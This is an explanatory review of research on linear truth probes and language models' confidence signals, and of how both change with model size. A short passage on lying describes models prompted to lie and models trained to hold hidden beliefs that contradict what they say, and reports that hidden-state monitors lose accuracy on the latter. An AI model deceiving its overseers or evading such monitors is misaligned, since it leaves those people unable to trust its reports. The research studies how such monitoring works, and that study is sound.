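# How model size affects linearly readable truth signals and language models' own confidence

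## What is measured: truth, correctness and four ways of reading them

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or piece of a word. It does this by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numerical weights that determine what it computes. Model size, or scale, is the number of parameters. Experiments on this subject cover models with about half a billion to 175 billion parameters, along with commercial models whose size is secret.

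Since about 2022, researchers have gathered evidence that language models carry information about what is true and about when their own answers are right. A very simple classifier can often tell true statements from false ones using only a model's internal activations. A model asked how likely its answer is to be correct will also often give a probability that is somewhat informative. Both signals tend to improve in larger models, though the evidence is weaker for confidence stated in words. It is harder to tell whether they improve at the same rate, partly because studies differ in what they predict, the methods they use and the scales on which they score the results.

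### Hidden states and linear probes

A language model processes text in layers, usually a few dozen. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state, which the next layer uses as input. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, the list has 3,584 entries at each of 28 layers. After the last layer, the model turns the latest token's hidden state into a score for each possible next token. A hidden state can depend only on its own token and the tokens before it.

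A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a label from a weighted sum of a hidden state's entries. To build one, researchers run the model over labelled examples, save the hidden state at a chosen layer and token, and look for weights that make the sum high for one label and low for the other. Training the probe does not change the model. The probe's weights form a vector w, which is also a direction in the space of hidden states. This direction is a truth direction if true and false statements separate along it.

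Two recipes for w are common. The difference of means takes the average hidden state of the true (or correct) examples and subtracts the average of the false ones:

w = μ_true − μ_false

The score of a new hidden state h is its position along w, counted from the midpoint μ between the two averages:

score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) chose this method in *No Answer Needed* because it is so crude that it can work only if the information lies along a fairly plain direction. In their models, the separation between the two classes was poor in early layers and close to its best from the middle of the network onward.

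Logistic regression fits w together with an offset b, so that the formula

p(true | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

gives the training labels as high a probability as possible. Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights (L2 regularisation). With thousands of entries and only a few hundred labels, some weighted sum will fit almost any labelling, random ones included. For the same reason only results on held-out examples count, and this matters more when the comparison is between sizes, since larger models tend to have longer hidden states and so hand the probe more weights to fit with.

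Logistic regression and the difference of means can give different directions. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes a case where truth varies along one direction and an unrelated feature varies along another that is not at right angles to it. Logistic regression tilts w away from the truth direction to cancel the interference, which helps it classify this particular data. The difference of means keeps w along the truth direction but loses some accuracy. Using w · Σ⁻¹h in place of w · h, where Σ is the covariance of the data within each class, can recover that accuracy on familiar data. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, and data is unlimited, this corrected rule and logistic regression give the same classifier.

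Either way, a successful probe shows that the information is present in linear form, but the model may not use it.

### Three targets

Studies of "truth" in language models predict at least three different labels, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Some studies test for a signal of whether a given statement is true. The researcher writes the statement, for instance that the city of Denver is in Vietnam, and the model only processes it. Marks and Tegmark read the hidden state at the closing full stop because their earlier tests had shown that information about the whole sentence collects there. Under their strict definition, a question followed by "France" has no truth value. A model that is told to answer wrongly and writes that Paris is in Egypt has still written a falsehood, even though it followed the instruction.

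Other researchers ask whether an answer the model has already given is right. The natural place to read this signal is the last token of the answer, and the label depends on what that particular model wrote. A third group, which includes Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, reads the last token of the question to predict whether the model's answer will be right. No answer exists yet, so the signal has to come from the question and whatever the model has computed about it.

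The choice of target changes what a comparison between model sizes means. The statement "Denver is in the United States" is true regardless of the model, so small and large models can be given the same test of statement truth. A test of answer correctness changes with the model because it uses the model's own answers, and a larger model makes fewer errors, of a different kind. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) tested 33 recent models on 1,500 exam questions in six subject groups, and the median number of errors per model and subject group was 20. A score based on so few errors is noisy, and it can differ between two models because the signal changed or because the set of errors did.

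A probe trained on correctness could also be tracking the model's own opinion of its answer, since the two usually agree. To separate them, Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, had four post-trained models (models with further training to follow instructions) answer mathematics and film questions, then asked each in a separate prompt whether it believed its answer. Lu then compared right answers that the model rejected with wrong answers that it endorsed. A difference-of-means direction fitted only to correctness labels on one subject and tested on the other scored the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones in all eight comparisons. The test included only questions on which a model produced both right and wrong answers and gave a confident verdict, so it is little guide to how often such conflicts arise. Still, a probe that works on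 a new subject may be tracking the model's opinion, in which case it would agree with the model's expressed confidence simply because both reflect that opinion.

### Four readouts

Of the four methods, the linear probe reads the hidden state most directly and needs the most access. It requires recording hidden states, which in practice means having the model's weights. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) notes that no provider of frontier models gives outside users hidden states. Outside researchers can therefore probe only models with public weights, which do not include the strongest models.

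One step further out is the logit margin. Before a model picks a token, it assigns every candidate a score, or logit. If the question calls for YES or NO, the margin m is the YES logit minus the NO logit. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, point out that the margin is itself a linear readout of the final hidden state:

m = u · h

Here u is the difference between the output weights for the two tokens. The formula is the same as a probe's, except that u was not fitted to the labels. If the model can answer only YES or NO, its answer depends only on the sign of m. Each step, from final hidden state to margin and from margin to word, can lose information about the right verdict but cannot add any.

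P(True) is a closely related measure. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed a model a question and an answer it had proposed, offered the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and recorded the probability it gave to (A). If only those two options count, and m is now the margin between them, then P(True) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)), so the margin and P(True) rank answers identically. Researchers read P(True) from the output probabilities, and the model never states it. A model that writes its most likely option would print "(A)" whether P(True) was 0.51 or 0.99.

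P(True) also differs from the probability the model assigns to the answer's exact wording. That probability can be low just because the same answer can be worded in many ways, such as "Washington" or "George Washington, the first US president".

Both the margin and P(True) require token probabilities, which are becoming harder to get. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents*, OpenAI has deprecated them on its reasoning endpoints. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that Google offered them with Gemini 2.5 Pro but withdrew them from 3.0 Pro onwards, and that Anthropic's Claude has never provided them.

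P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that the model can answer a question, predicted without any answer as input. Kadavath and colleagues added an extra output (a "head") to the model and trained it to predict this. They sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, the training data contained the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". At test time they took the head's output at the last token of the question. P(IK) resembles an in-advance linear probe, except that they trained the entire model along with the head. Training may therefore have created or sharpened information that was hard to read in the original hidden states, so P(IK) is further removed from those states than P(True) is. Measuring P(IK) requires the weights, a labelled set of questions and the computing power to retrain the model.

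Verbalized confidence is a level that the model writes out, such as "90%" or "medium". Measuring it requires only the model's text. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained GPT-3 to add such a level after its answers to arithmetic problems. In a more recent study, Cacioli asked for a number from 0 to 100 in the prompt. The loss-of-information argument does not apply here, because a model that writes out reasoning first can compute things that were absent when it finished processing the question.

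Models sometimes leave out their confidence number. In the computer-use benchmark, it was missing from about half of the calls to Gemini under one prompt. Cacioli withdrew a finding about the open model GPT-oss-120B after discovering that 980 of its 1,500 confidence values were a default of 50 filled in by the parsing software. Results also depend on how confidence is elicited. Twenty of Cacioli's models had also taken a test in which they chose to keep or withdraw each answer. How well a model separated right from wrong answers on that test did not predict how well its stated confidence did so on the exam questions (rank correlation 0.00).

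### Ranking and calibration

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct item scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

In a hypothetical set of five answers, three are right, with scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two are wrong, with scores 0.6 and 0.3. They form six pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in five of these pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Halving every score leaves the order, and therefore AUROC, unchanged. But the halved scores are much worse as probabilities, because their average falls from 0.6, which matches the share of right answers, to 0.3.

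Calibration is agreement between stated probability and actual frequency. About 70% of the answers given a probability of 70% should be right. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by score, finds the gap between the average score and the share of correct answers in each bin, and averages the gaps. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions. For five answers, two bins are enough, one with the two lowest scores and one with the three highest, each weighted by the number of answers it holds. The Brier score, which uses no bins, is the average of (p − c)², where p is the stated probability and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It penalises both poor ranking and poor calibration.

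| Scores for the five answers | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| All halved | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0.50 | 0 | 0.24 |

The last row shows that even perfectly calibrated scores may not help a user decide which answer to trust. All five scores equal the overall success rate, so they fall in one bin and the ECE is zero. ECE also depends on how the scores are binned. With a single bin, the original scores would have an ECE of zero too.

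In an extreme case reported by Villuri and colleagues, the small model Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all 1,200 logical conclusions it was given to check. Half were invalid, so its accuracy was 50%. Yet its logit margins ranked valid above invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. The model never answered NO because every margin was above zero, the point at which its answer would have switched.

A difference-of-means score is a distance, so it has no calibration to measure until someone converts it into a probability. Comparisons between internal and expressed signals therefore mostly use AUROC, and an improvement in the calibration of stated confidence has no direct counterpart in the internal signals.

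### What "more linearly readable" can mean

The claim that larger models hold more readable signals can rest on probes' higher accuracy on familiar data, where training and test examples come from the same source. This result is the easiest to get and to misread. On Marks and Tegmark's statements about which country a city is in, truth correlates at 0.85 with how much probability the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model assigns to the text, so a probe could do well by detecting plausibility rather than truth.

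Testing whether a probe transfers to different data is more demanding. A probe that tracks plausibility would fail on negated versions of the same statements, where the correlation between plausibility and truth is −0.63. Researchers can also change the topic, the grammar or the logical structure of the argument. Villuri and colleagues changed the logical structure, always testing on one absent from the probe's training data. Good transfer rules out many shortcuts tied to one dataset, though Lu's result limits what it proves about the probe's target.

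Finding the signal may also take fewer labels in larger models. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) measured how many labels one type of probe needed to get halfway from chance to its best attainable result on true and false statements. It needed 8,200 with a 0.5-billion-parameter model and 240 with a 72-billion-parameter model. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also needed fewer examples in larger models. Across their models, 160 examples gave a robust direction, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of 48,540. Studies that train every probe on plentiful data can miss this gain.

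AUROC can make steady progress look as if it is slowing, because it cannot rise above 1. Suppose that AUROC starts at 0.84 and each step up in size halves the number of wrongly ordered pairs. AUROC then rises to 0.92, 0.96 and 0.98, with gains that shrink from 0.08 to 0.04 to 0.02. On an ordinary chart the curve flattens, although the rate of improvement has not changed. Wu and Wei therefore use probe error, 1 − AUROC, on a logarithmic scale, where equal proportional reductions take up equal distances. For seven sizes of Qwen2.5, the AUROC values level off towards 1, while the errors fall along a straight line.

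This scale needs good data. On several public safety datasets, Wu and Wei's probe already scored near the maximum with 32 labels, which leaves almost no error to track. When scores are that high, a few mislabelled test items can outweigh a real difference between models.

The choice of scale can determine which of two signals seems to improve faster. If stated confidence goes from an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.70 while a probe goes from 0.96 to 0.98, confidence gains five times as many points. But the probe's gap to a perfect score of 1 shrinks by half, while confidence's gap shrinks by only a quarter.

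## True and false statements in small and large models

The claim that truth becomes easier to read as models grow comes from Marks and Tegmark, who compared LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (7B, 13B and 70B). They plotted the models' hidden states, tested probes on unfamiliar kinds of statement, and edited the hidden states while the model was running. Meta released LLaMA-2 in 2023 and its models are now far behind the frontier, but later researchers still compare their results with this study's.

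### Easy facts on varied topics

Marks and Tegmark wanted to know whether a model represents truth in the same way across very different statements. They needed easy facts, because a probe is unlikely to find the truth value of a fact the model never learned. Most of the statements came from templates. One set is about which country a city is in, and another is about what a Spanish word means in English. Two more compare numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine, one using "larger than", as in "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and the other using "smaller than". Marks and Tegmark also inserted "not" into the city and translation statements, and joined pairs of city statements with "and" or "or".

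Each half of a joined "and" statement was independently true with probability 1/√2, or about 0.71, so that half of the whole statements were true. If each half had been true half the time, only a quarter of the whole statements would have been true. Three messier collections from earlier research, covering companies, general claims and assorted facts, were used only for testing.

The researchers also checked whether their probes were detecting plausibility rather than truth. They had an earlier 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model generate 10,000 passages of nonfactual text, each ending in either the model's most likely next token or its 100th most likely. A probe trained to distinguish these endings learns only about plausibility. If it separated true from false statements as well as the other probes did, those probes might be detecting plausibility too.

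To find where in the text to read the hidden state, the researchers ran the model on two versions of a prompt. Both began with a few statements labelled TRUE or FALSE. The first ended with the false claim that Chicago is in Canada, and the second replaced Chicago with Toronto, which made the claim true. The researchers then copied hidden states one at a time from the Toronto run into the Chicago run and recorded how far the answer moved towards TRUE. Three groups of states were influential: those over the city's name, those that already held the answer, and those over the statement's last word and full stop. In the 70B model, the last group was influential for city statements but not for translations, so a fixed reading position may suit the largest model less well than the others.

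### From surface features to a shared direction

The plots used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of hidden states varies most, without using labels. True and false statements will separate in such a plot only if truth is one of the largest differences between the statements, which is a stricter condition than a probe has to meet.

Marks and Tegmark plotted the "larger than" and "smaller than" statements together for three model sizes. In the 7B model, the statements clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false statements separated within each set, but in opposite directions, so a probe trained on "larger than" statements would classify true "smaller than" statements as false. In the 70B model, both sets separated along a common direction.

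Their explanation is that one feature tracks truth in both sets of statements, while another correlates with truth in one set and with falsehood in the other. For cities, the second feature might be how closely the terms are associated. "The city of Beijing is in China" is true, and Beijing and China are closely associated. Adding "not" makes the statement false but doesn't remove the association. For numbers, a feature such as "the first number is the bigger one" would behave the same way, matching truth for "larger than" and reversing it for "smaller than".

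A little algebra shows how this could produce all the patterns. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let a be +1 or −1 for strong or weak association. Suppose the hidden state contains t·u + a·v, where u and v are directions at right angles. In plain statements a = t, so the difference of means is 2(u + v). In negated ones a = −t, and it is 2(u − v). The cosine of the angle between these two directions is

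cos = (‖u‖² − ‖v‖²) / (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)

The two directions nearly align (cosine near 1) when the truth component u is much longer than v, are nearly opposite (cosine near −1) when v is much longer, and are perpendicular when u and v are equally long. In the 13B model, the directions for cities and their negations are opposite in early layers, then become perpendicular, and finally align. Moving to deeper layers within one model thus has an effect similar to increasing model size.

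A training set of half plain and half negated statements should fix this, because the association terms then cancel and the difference of means is 2u, which is the truth component alone.

### Transfer and interventions

The transfer tests support this. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on one or two sets of statements and tested them on all the others. Training on statements together with their opposites improved accuracy on the other sets, and probes on the larger models did better. At both 13B and 70B, probes trained only on number comparisons classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly with each of three probing methods, even though the two sets share almost no vocabulary or grammar. The plausibility probes did well where truth and plausibility agree, but worse than chance on some sets where they conflict.

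This is evidence for better transfer, the more demanding sense of "more readable", but there are exceptions. For example, a difference-of-means probe trained on statements about cities and their negations did poorly at 70B, and the researchers could not explain why.

Their remaining experiment asked whether the model uses the direction. They showed the model two labelled translations and a third to judge, and recorded the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. Call the average of this difference D_true for true statements and D_false for false ones. They then added the probe's direction to the hidden states at the end of each false statement, scaled so that the probe would take the average false statement for the average true one. With D*_false as the new average, the normalized indirect effect is

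NIE = (D*_false − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

If D_true is 0.6, D_false is −0.4, and the edit raises D_false to 0.2, then the edit has covered 0.6 of a gap of 1.0, so the effect is 0.6. An effect of 0 means the edit did nothing, 1 means the model calls false statements true as confidently as it does true ones, and a value above 1 means the edit overshot. The reverse test subtracted the direction from true statements.

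| Direction fitted to | Method | 13B: false→true, true→false | 70B: false→true, true→false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77, 0.90 | 0.58, 0.89 |
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13, 0.19 | 0.55, 0.99 |
| Cities and negations | Difference of means | 0.85, 0.97 | 0.81, 0.95 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33, 0.52 | 0.61, 1.00 |
| "Larger than" | Difference of means | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.67, 1.01 |
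| "Larger than" | Logistic regression | 0.28, 0.27 | 0.61, 0.96 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Difference of means | 0.26, 0.53 | 0.66, 1.03 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Logistic regression | 0.07, 0.13 | 0.54, 1.02 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70, 0.54 | 0.68, 0.27 |

The difference-of-means direction from both kinds of comparison is much stronger at 70B than at 13B, rising from 0.26 and 0.53 to 0.66 and 1.03. This fits the plots, in which the two kinds of comparison share a direction only at 70B. But the difference-of-means direction from cities, already strong at 13B, is weaker at 70B in the false-to-true test, while every logistic regression direction is stronger. So part of what changes with size is how well logistic regression finds a direction that the model uses.

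The plausibility row makes the whole experiment harder to interpret. At 13B, the plausibility direction moved the model more than the direction from both kinds of comparison, although it came from text with no truth value. Truth and plausibility correlate at 0.95 on the translations, so pushing a statement towards "plausible" is nearly the same as pushing it towards "true". Intervening on negated translations, where the correlation is −0.89, would have been a better test of whether the direction represents truth or plausibility.

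The study is also limited to one model family at three sizes, and the published interventions cover only two of those sizes. Three sizes are too few for fitting a curve, and Marks and Tegmark did not attempt it. Wu and Wei later fitted one for probe error. The statements are all simple and uncontroversial, so the results cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" or "easy to verify". The experiments also do not explain why training would produce a truth direction, a question other researchers have studied in a toy model.

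### Negation

Researchers take care with negated statements partly because of an objection from two philosophers, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023). In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, they rebuilt published truth probes for a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters, using small neural networks that are more flexible than linear probes. After training on other topics, the probes classified 81% to 83% of plain scientific statements correctly, depending on the layer. On negated versions of such statements, accuracy was 37% to 41%, which is worse than chance. Adding the plain scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements to only 53% to 60%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that merely correlates with truth in the training data.

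The two-feature account explains why accuracy fell below chance. A probe that reads mostly association will get negated statements backwards. Marks and Tegmark also showed that training on negated statements about cities helped with negated statements about translations, so what a probe learned about negation carried over to a new topic. It is less clear why this hardly happened in the earlier experiment. The 550 negated statements made up about 3% of the training data there, compared with half in the LLaMA-2 study, which leaves most of the association in place. The earlier probes also read layers close to the output, and many of their statements were less clear-cut.

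Levinstein and Herrmann tested only one model, so their results cannot show whether others fail on negation in the same way. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, compared eight Llama models. For each of six topics, they trained probes on plain statements and tested them on negations of the same facts, counting a topic as passed if AUROC was above 0.5. The probes passed no topics on Llama-2-7B, four on Llama-2-13B, four on Llama-3.1-8B, five on Llama-3.1-70B and all six on the post-trained version of the 70B model. Bao and colleagues argued that the failures come from the model and not the probe, because weaker models have no consistent truth direction to find.

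The ordering is evidence that transfer is better in stronger models, but it is weaker evidence about size. Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B are nearly the same size, yet one passed no topics and the other passed four. The difference must come mostly from how Meta trained them. Bao and colleagues attribute the ordering to general capability. Their threshold for passing is also low. In the algebra above, a difference-of-means probe trained on plain statements scores above 0.5 on negated ones whenever u is longer than v, so a pass shows only that truth outweighs association.

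The result also depends on which layer is probed. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) probed every layer of four post-trained models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on plain city statements was nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, its AUROC was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10 and recovered only in the middle of the network. Following *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024), they also measured two directions in each layer. One, the general direction, separates true from false whether or not the statement is negated, and the other reverses with negation. At layer 12 each accounted for about a third of the truth-related variation, and by layer 16 the general direction accounted for more than the other.

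Bao and colleagues had read the base version of this same model at layer 12, so some of its failed topics may be due to reading too early a layer. In all four models that Poulis and colleagues tested, transfer among simple city statements, including negated ones, was strong in later layers, even with only 2 billion parameters. LLaMA-2 showed the shared direction only in larger models, but newer models do not need 13 billion parameters to show it.

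A probe can fail to transfer even when the model has a linear truth signal, as results from a still smaller model show. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) reports that a direction fitted to plain facts in Qwen2.5-1.5B had an AUROC of 0.981 on other plain facts but 0.079 on negated ones, almost a complete reversal. The plain and negated truth directions had a cosine of −0.415. By the formula above, the component that flips with negation was about 1.6 times as long as the one that tracks truth. Yet adding the plain and negated directions together gave a direction with an AUROC of 0.954 on negated facts. The 1.5-billion-parameter model therefore had the truth component, but a probe trained only on plain statements could not isolate it, so not every failure is due to the model. The right direction seems easier to find from poorly chosen training data in a larger model or a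 later layer.

### How far transfer reaches

Probes did worse on some statements more complex than negations. Poulis and colleagues also used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France", followed by a list. Probes were almost perfect on two-city lists, where the model can check each city separately. With three or more cities the model has to count, and even a probe trained on such statements did worse. For five-city lists in Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on that task reached an AUROC of 0.82, and one trained on two-city lists reached 0.57. Transfer to the counting tasks stayed low in all four models, so increasing model size from 2 to 9 billion parameters did not remove the problem.

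The truth direction also depends on the wording of the prompt. Asking the model whether a statement was correct, instead of just presenting it, made the direction for simple facts almost perpendicular to the original one in some layers. Two studies may therefore find different directions simply because they used different prompts.

Transfer from statements to questions and answers works better than the counting results might suggest, at least in one model. Bao and colleagues trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on simple statements and applied them to the model's own answers to trivia questions. The probe accepted 80.3% of the sampled answers, and 64.1% of those were right, compared with 55.3% of all sampled answers. The probe therefore helped select correct answers, but more than a third of those it accepted were still wrong. Bao and colleagues did not repeat this filtering at other model sizes.

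### Familiar data and very small models

Size matters much less when the test statements come from the same source as the training statements. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. Their main dataset was TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, each with right and wrong answers. The models read these answers instead of writing their own, so the test measures how well probes detect truth in given text. Probes on the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, gave an AUROC of 0.80, and those on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 gave 0.95.

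Vicidomini tested 14 models, all below 4 billion parameters, on pairs of statements that differ in one word. The probe reads the hidden state at the full stop that ends each statement, so it cannot succeed just by recognising the word that changed. In both studies, most model families improve with size.

| Study | Model family | AUROC on familiar data, by number of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | GPT-2 | 0.80 (124M), 0.84 (355M), 0.84 (774M) |
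| Cho and colleagues | Llama-3.1 and 3.2 | 0.93 (1B), 0.97 (3B), 0.92 (8B) |
| Cho and colleagues | Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 | 0.91 (1.5B), 0.94 (7B), 0.95 (14B) |
| Vicidomini | Qwen2.5 | 0.76 (0.5B), 0.85 (1.5B), 0.88 (3B) |
| Vicidomini | Llama-3.2 | 0.83 (1B), 0.90 (3B) |
| Vicidomini | Granite | 0.81 (1B), 0.83 (3B) |

For Qwen2.5, probe error falls by half, from 0.238 to 0.118, as parameters increase sixfold. Many of the differences on TruthfulQA, however, are within the spread between test folds, which runs from 0.01 to 0.04. Parameter count is also a poor guide to probe accuracy when models come from different families and don't share a training recipe. Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, scored 0.759, slightly below the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. OLMo-2-1B scored 0.644, while TinyLlama, which is about the same size, scored 0.831.

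The gap between the smallest models and the rest is much wider when probes are tested on datasets they weren't trained on. When Cho and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA and tested them on three other datasets, GPT-2 averaged 0.50, which is chance. Larger models were not much better, and the best, Qwen2-7B, reached 0.66. Training on several datasets and testing on one left out raised Qwen2-7B to 0.91 but left GPT-2 at 0.50. The other datasets do have a readable signal, because classifiers fitted to each one separately scored above chance in every model tested. GPT-2 seems to have different directions for different datasets, and the probes found none that works across them. GPT-2's 0.80 is therefore evidence only about accuracy on familiar data, and it may rest on features peculiar to TruthfulQA.

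Cho and colleagues acknowledge that factors other than size could explain this gap. All their models below 1 billion parameters were base models, and all the larger ones were post-trained. Vicidomini's results provide a partial check because they include base and post-trained versions of two models. Post-training raised the probe's AUROC from 0.882 to 0.883 for Qwen2.5-3B and from 0.875 to 0.883 for Gemma-2-2B, so it is unlikely to account for much of the difference on familiar data. It is still unclear whether post-training improves transfer. GPT-2 is also several years older than the other models, which may also contribute to the gap.

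These experiments provide little evidence on whether larger models need fewer labels. On GPT-2, Cho and colleagues compared distances to the average right and wrong answer, and got an AUROC of 0.69 from 25 labelled examples and 0.76 from 100. Wu and Wei's probe needed thousands of labels for a somewhat larger model. Label counts evidently depend so much on the data and the classifier that only comparisons within one study are meaningful.

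Vicidomini also warns against drawing conclusions from a few model sizes, though about a different property. Each layer of a language model adds two contributions to the hidden state. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Just after the layer where truth was easiest to read, the feed-forward contribution tended to weaken the signal. Switching it off for three layers raised AUROC from 0.574 to 0.785 in TinyLlama and from 0.793 to 0.846 in Qwen2.5-3B. In an earlier analysis of four models, this opposition between attention and the feed-forward network seemed to depend on model size, but across ten models it no longer tracked parameter count. Vicidomini does not conclude that size is irrelevant, because measurements on 250 pairs of statements were too noisy to settle the question. The result also doesn't contradict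 the gains in probe accuracy within families. Marks and Tegmark had only three models, so their pattern could have been just as fragile, but later transfer tests supported it.

Research on lying covers the widest range of model sizes. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four lie detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, which were prompted to lie for various reasons. Two of the detectors were probes on hidden states, one used output probabilities, and one was a judge that read the model's written reasoning. All four worked better on more capable models, including the two that didn't use hidden states. Cooney then tried them on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said. Both probes and the output-probability detector became much less accurate. The judge still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had also used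 the written reasoning to verify those beliefs.

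## A scaling law for probe error

In October 2026, Wu and Wei reported the widest test of model size so far, using 20 base models from five families with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained two types of probe on ten numbers of labels, from 32 to one million, and repeated each run with three random seeds. Companies use probes to monitor models for unsafe behaviour, and Wu and Wei wanted to help them predict how well a probe on a new model would work before paying for labels.

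### Pairs that differ in one object

The Truth dataset comes from Wikidata5M, a large collection of facts, each stored as a subject, a relation and an object. Wu and Wei wrote one sentence template for each of 37 relations. Each subject appears in two statements that differ only in the object. "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true, and the same sentence with "United States Marine Corps" is false. The false object is always the true object of another subject in the same relation, so a probe gains little by learning which objects tend to appear in false statements.

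The researchers chose relations in which a subject normally has only one object, since otherwise the swapped statement might also be true. They drew subjects from every level of fame, so many are obscure. The dataset contains about 1.15 million statements, including 36,000 in the test set. Five further datasets cover sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim), policy violations, harmful requests, jailbreaks, and prompt injection (instructions contained in data the model reads).

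No relation appears in both the training and the test statements. A probe might be trained on statements about military service and birthplaces, for example, and then tested on statements about who is married to whom. Every result on this dataset therefore measures transfer to new relations.

The transfer test has limits, however. All the statements are plain and affirmative, so the test cannot detect the failures on negation described earlier. The true object is also usually the one more closely associated with the subject (a = t in the earlier algebra), so a probe that detected only association would score well. In two of the test relations, spelling also helps separate true statements from false ones. A classifier using only the text reached an AUROC of 0.85 on given names, where the true statement about Genichi Kawakami ends in "Gen'ichi" and the false one in "Angelo".

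### Error against model size

Most of the results use an all-layer probe. At each token, it takes a weighted sum of the hidden states from every layer. It then smooths these scores along the text, and the highest smoothed score becomes the score for the whole text. With a million labels, this probe's error on Qwen2.5 falls from 0.18 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 at 72 billion. Wu and Wei fitted the errors with a power law:

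E(N) = A · N^(−α)

N is the number of parameters in billions, A = 0.15 is the predicted error at one billion, and α = 0.22 sets how fast the error falls. The errors of all seven models lie within 0.012 of the curve. Doubling the size multiplies the error by 2^(−0.22), or 0.86. At that rate, halving the error takes more than 20 times as many parameters.

The other families also follow power laws, but with different slopes. Each doubling of parameter count multiplies the error by 0.76 in Qwen3.5 and by 0.93 in Ministral-3. Halving the error would take five or six times as many parameters in Qwen3.5 and several hundred times as many in Ministral-3.

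Some of this spread comes from fitting the law to narrow ranges of model size. When Wu and Wei fitted it to only two neighbouring Qwen2.5 sizes, α ranged from −0.08 to 0.57, and was negative for one pair because the larger model had the higher error. Three neighbouring sizes gave 0.10 to 0.28, and four gave 0.17 to 0.25. Ministral-3 has three sizes, the largest less than four times the smallest. OLMo-3 has only two, and a line fits any two points exactly. But the slopes of Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 are steeper than any Qwen2.5 shows over a similar range of sizes, so families do seem to differ. The variation within Qwen2.5 is still a reason for caution about any comparison of two or three models.

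Because a good prediction is stronger evidence than a good fit, the researchers also fitted the law to a family's smaller models and predicted the error of the next size up, for both probes and all six tasks. The prediction fell within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases. However, guessing "no change" often comes close too, because error differs little between neighbouring sizes. Predicting across a larger gap in size is a stronger test. When fitted to Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters, the law predicted the error of the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models to within 0.02 in 68% of 22 cases, compared with 23% for guessing "no change".

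### Error against labels

With very few labels, every probe is near chance, an error of 0.5. As labels accumulate, the error falls towards E(N), which acts as a floor. Wu and Wei describe the descent with one more constant, B, which is 3,400 for Qwen2.5:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D·√N)

D is the number of labels, and the fraction B / (B + D·√N) is the share of the distance from chance to the floor that remains. The fraction equals 1 when there are no labels and one half when D = B/√N. A larger model has a lower floor and also needs fewer labels to cover the same share of that distance, with a model four times as large needing half as many.

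Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, has 7.62 billion parameters. With 10,000 labels, the calculation is:

1. The floor is 0.15 × 7.62^(−0.22) = 0.096.
2. D·√N is 10,000 × 2.76 = 27,600.
3. The remaining share is 3,400 / (3,400 + 27,600) = 0.11.
4. The predicted error is 0.096 + (0.5 − 0.096) × 0.11 = 0.14.

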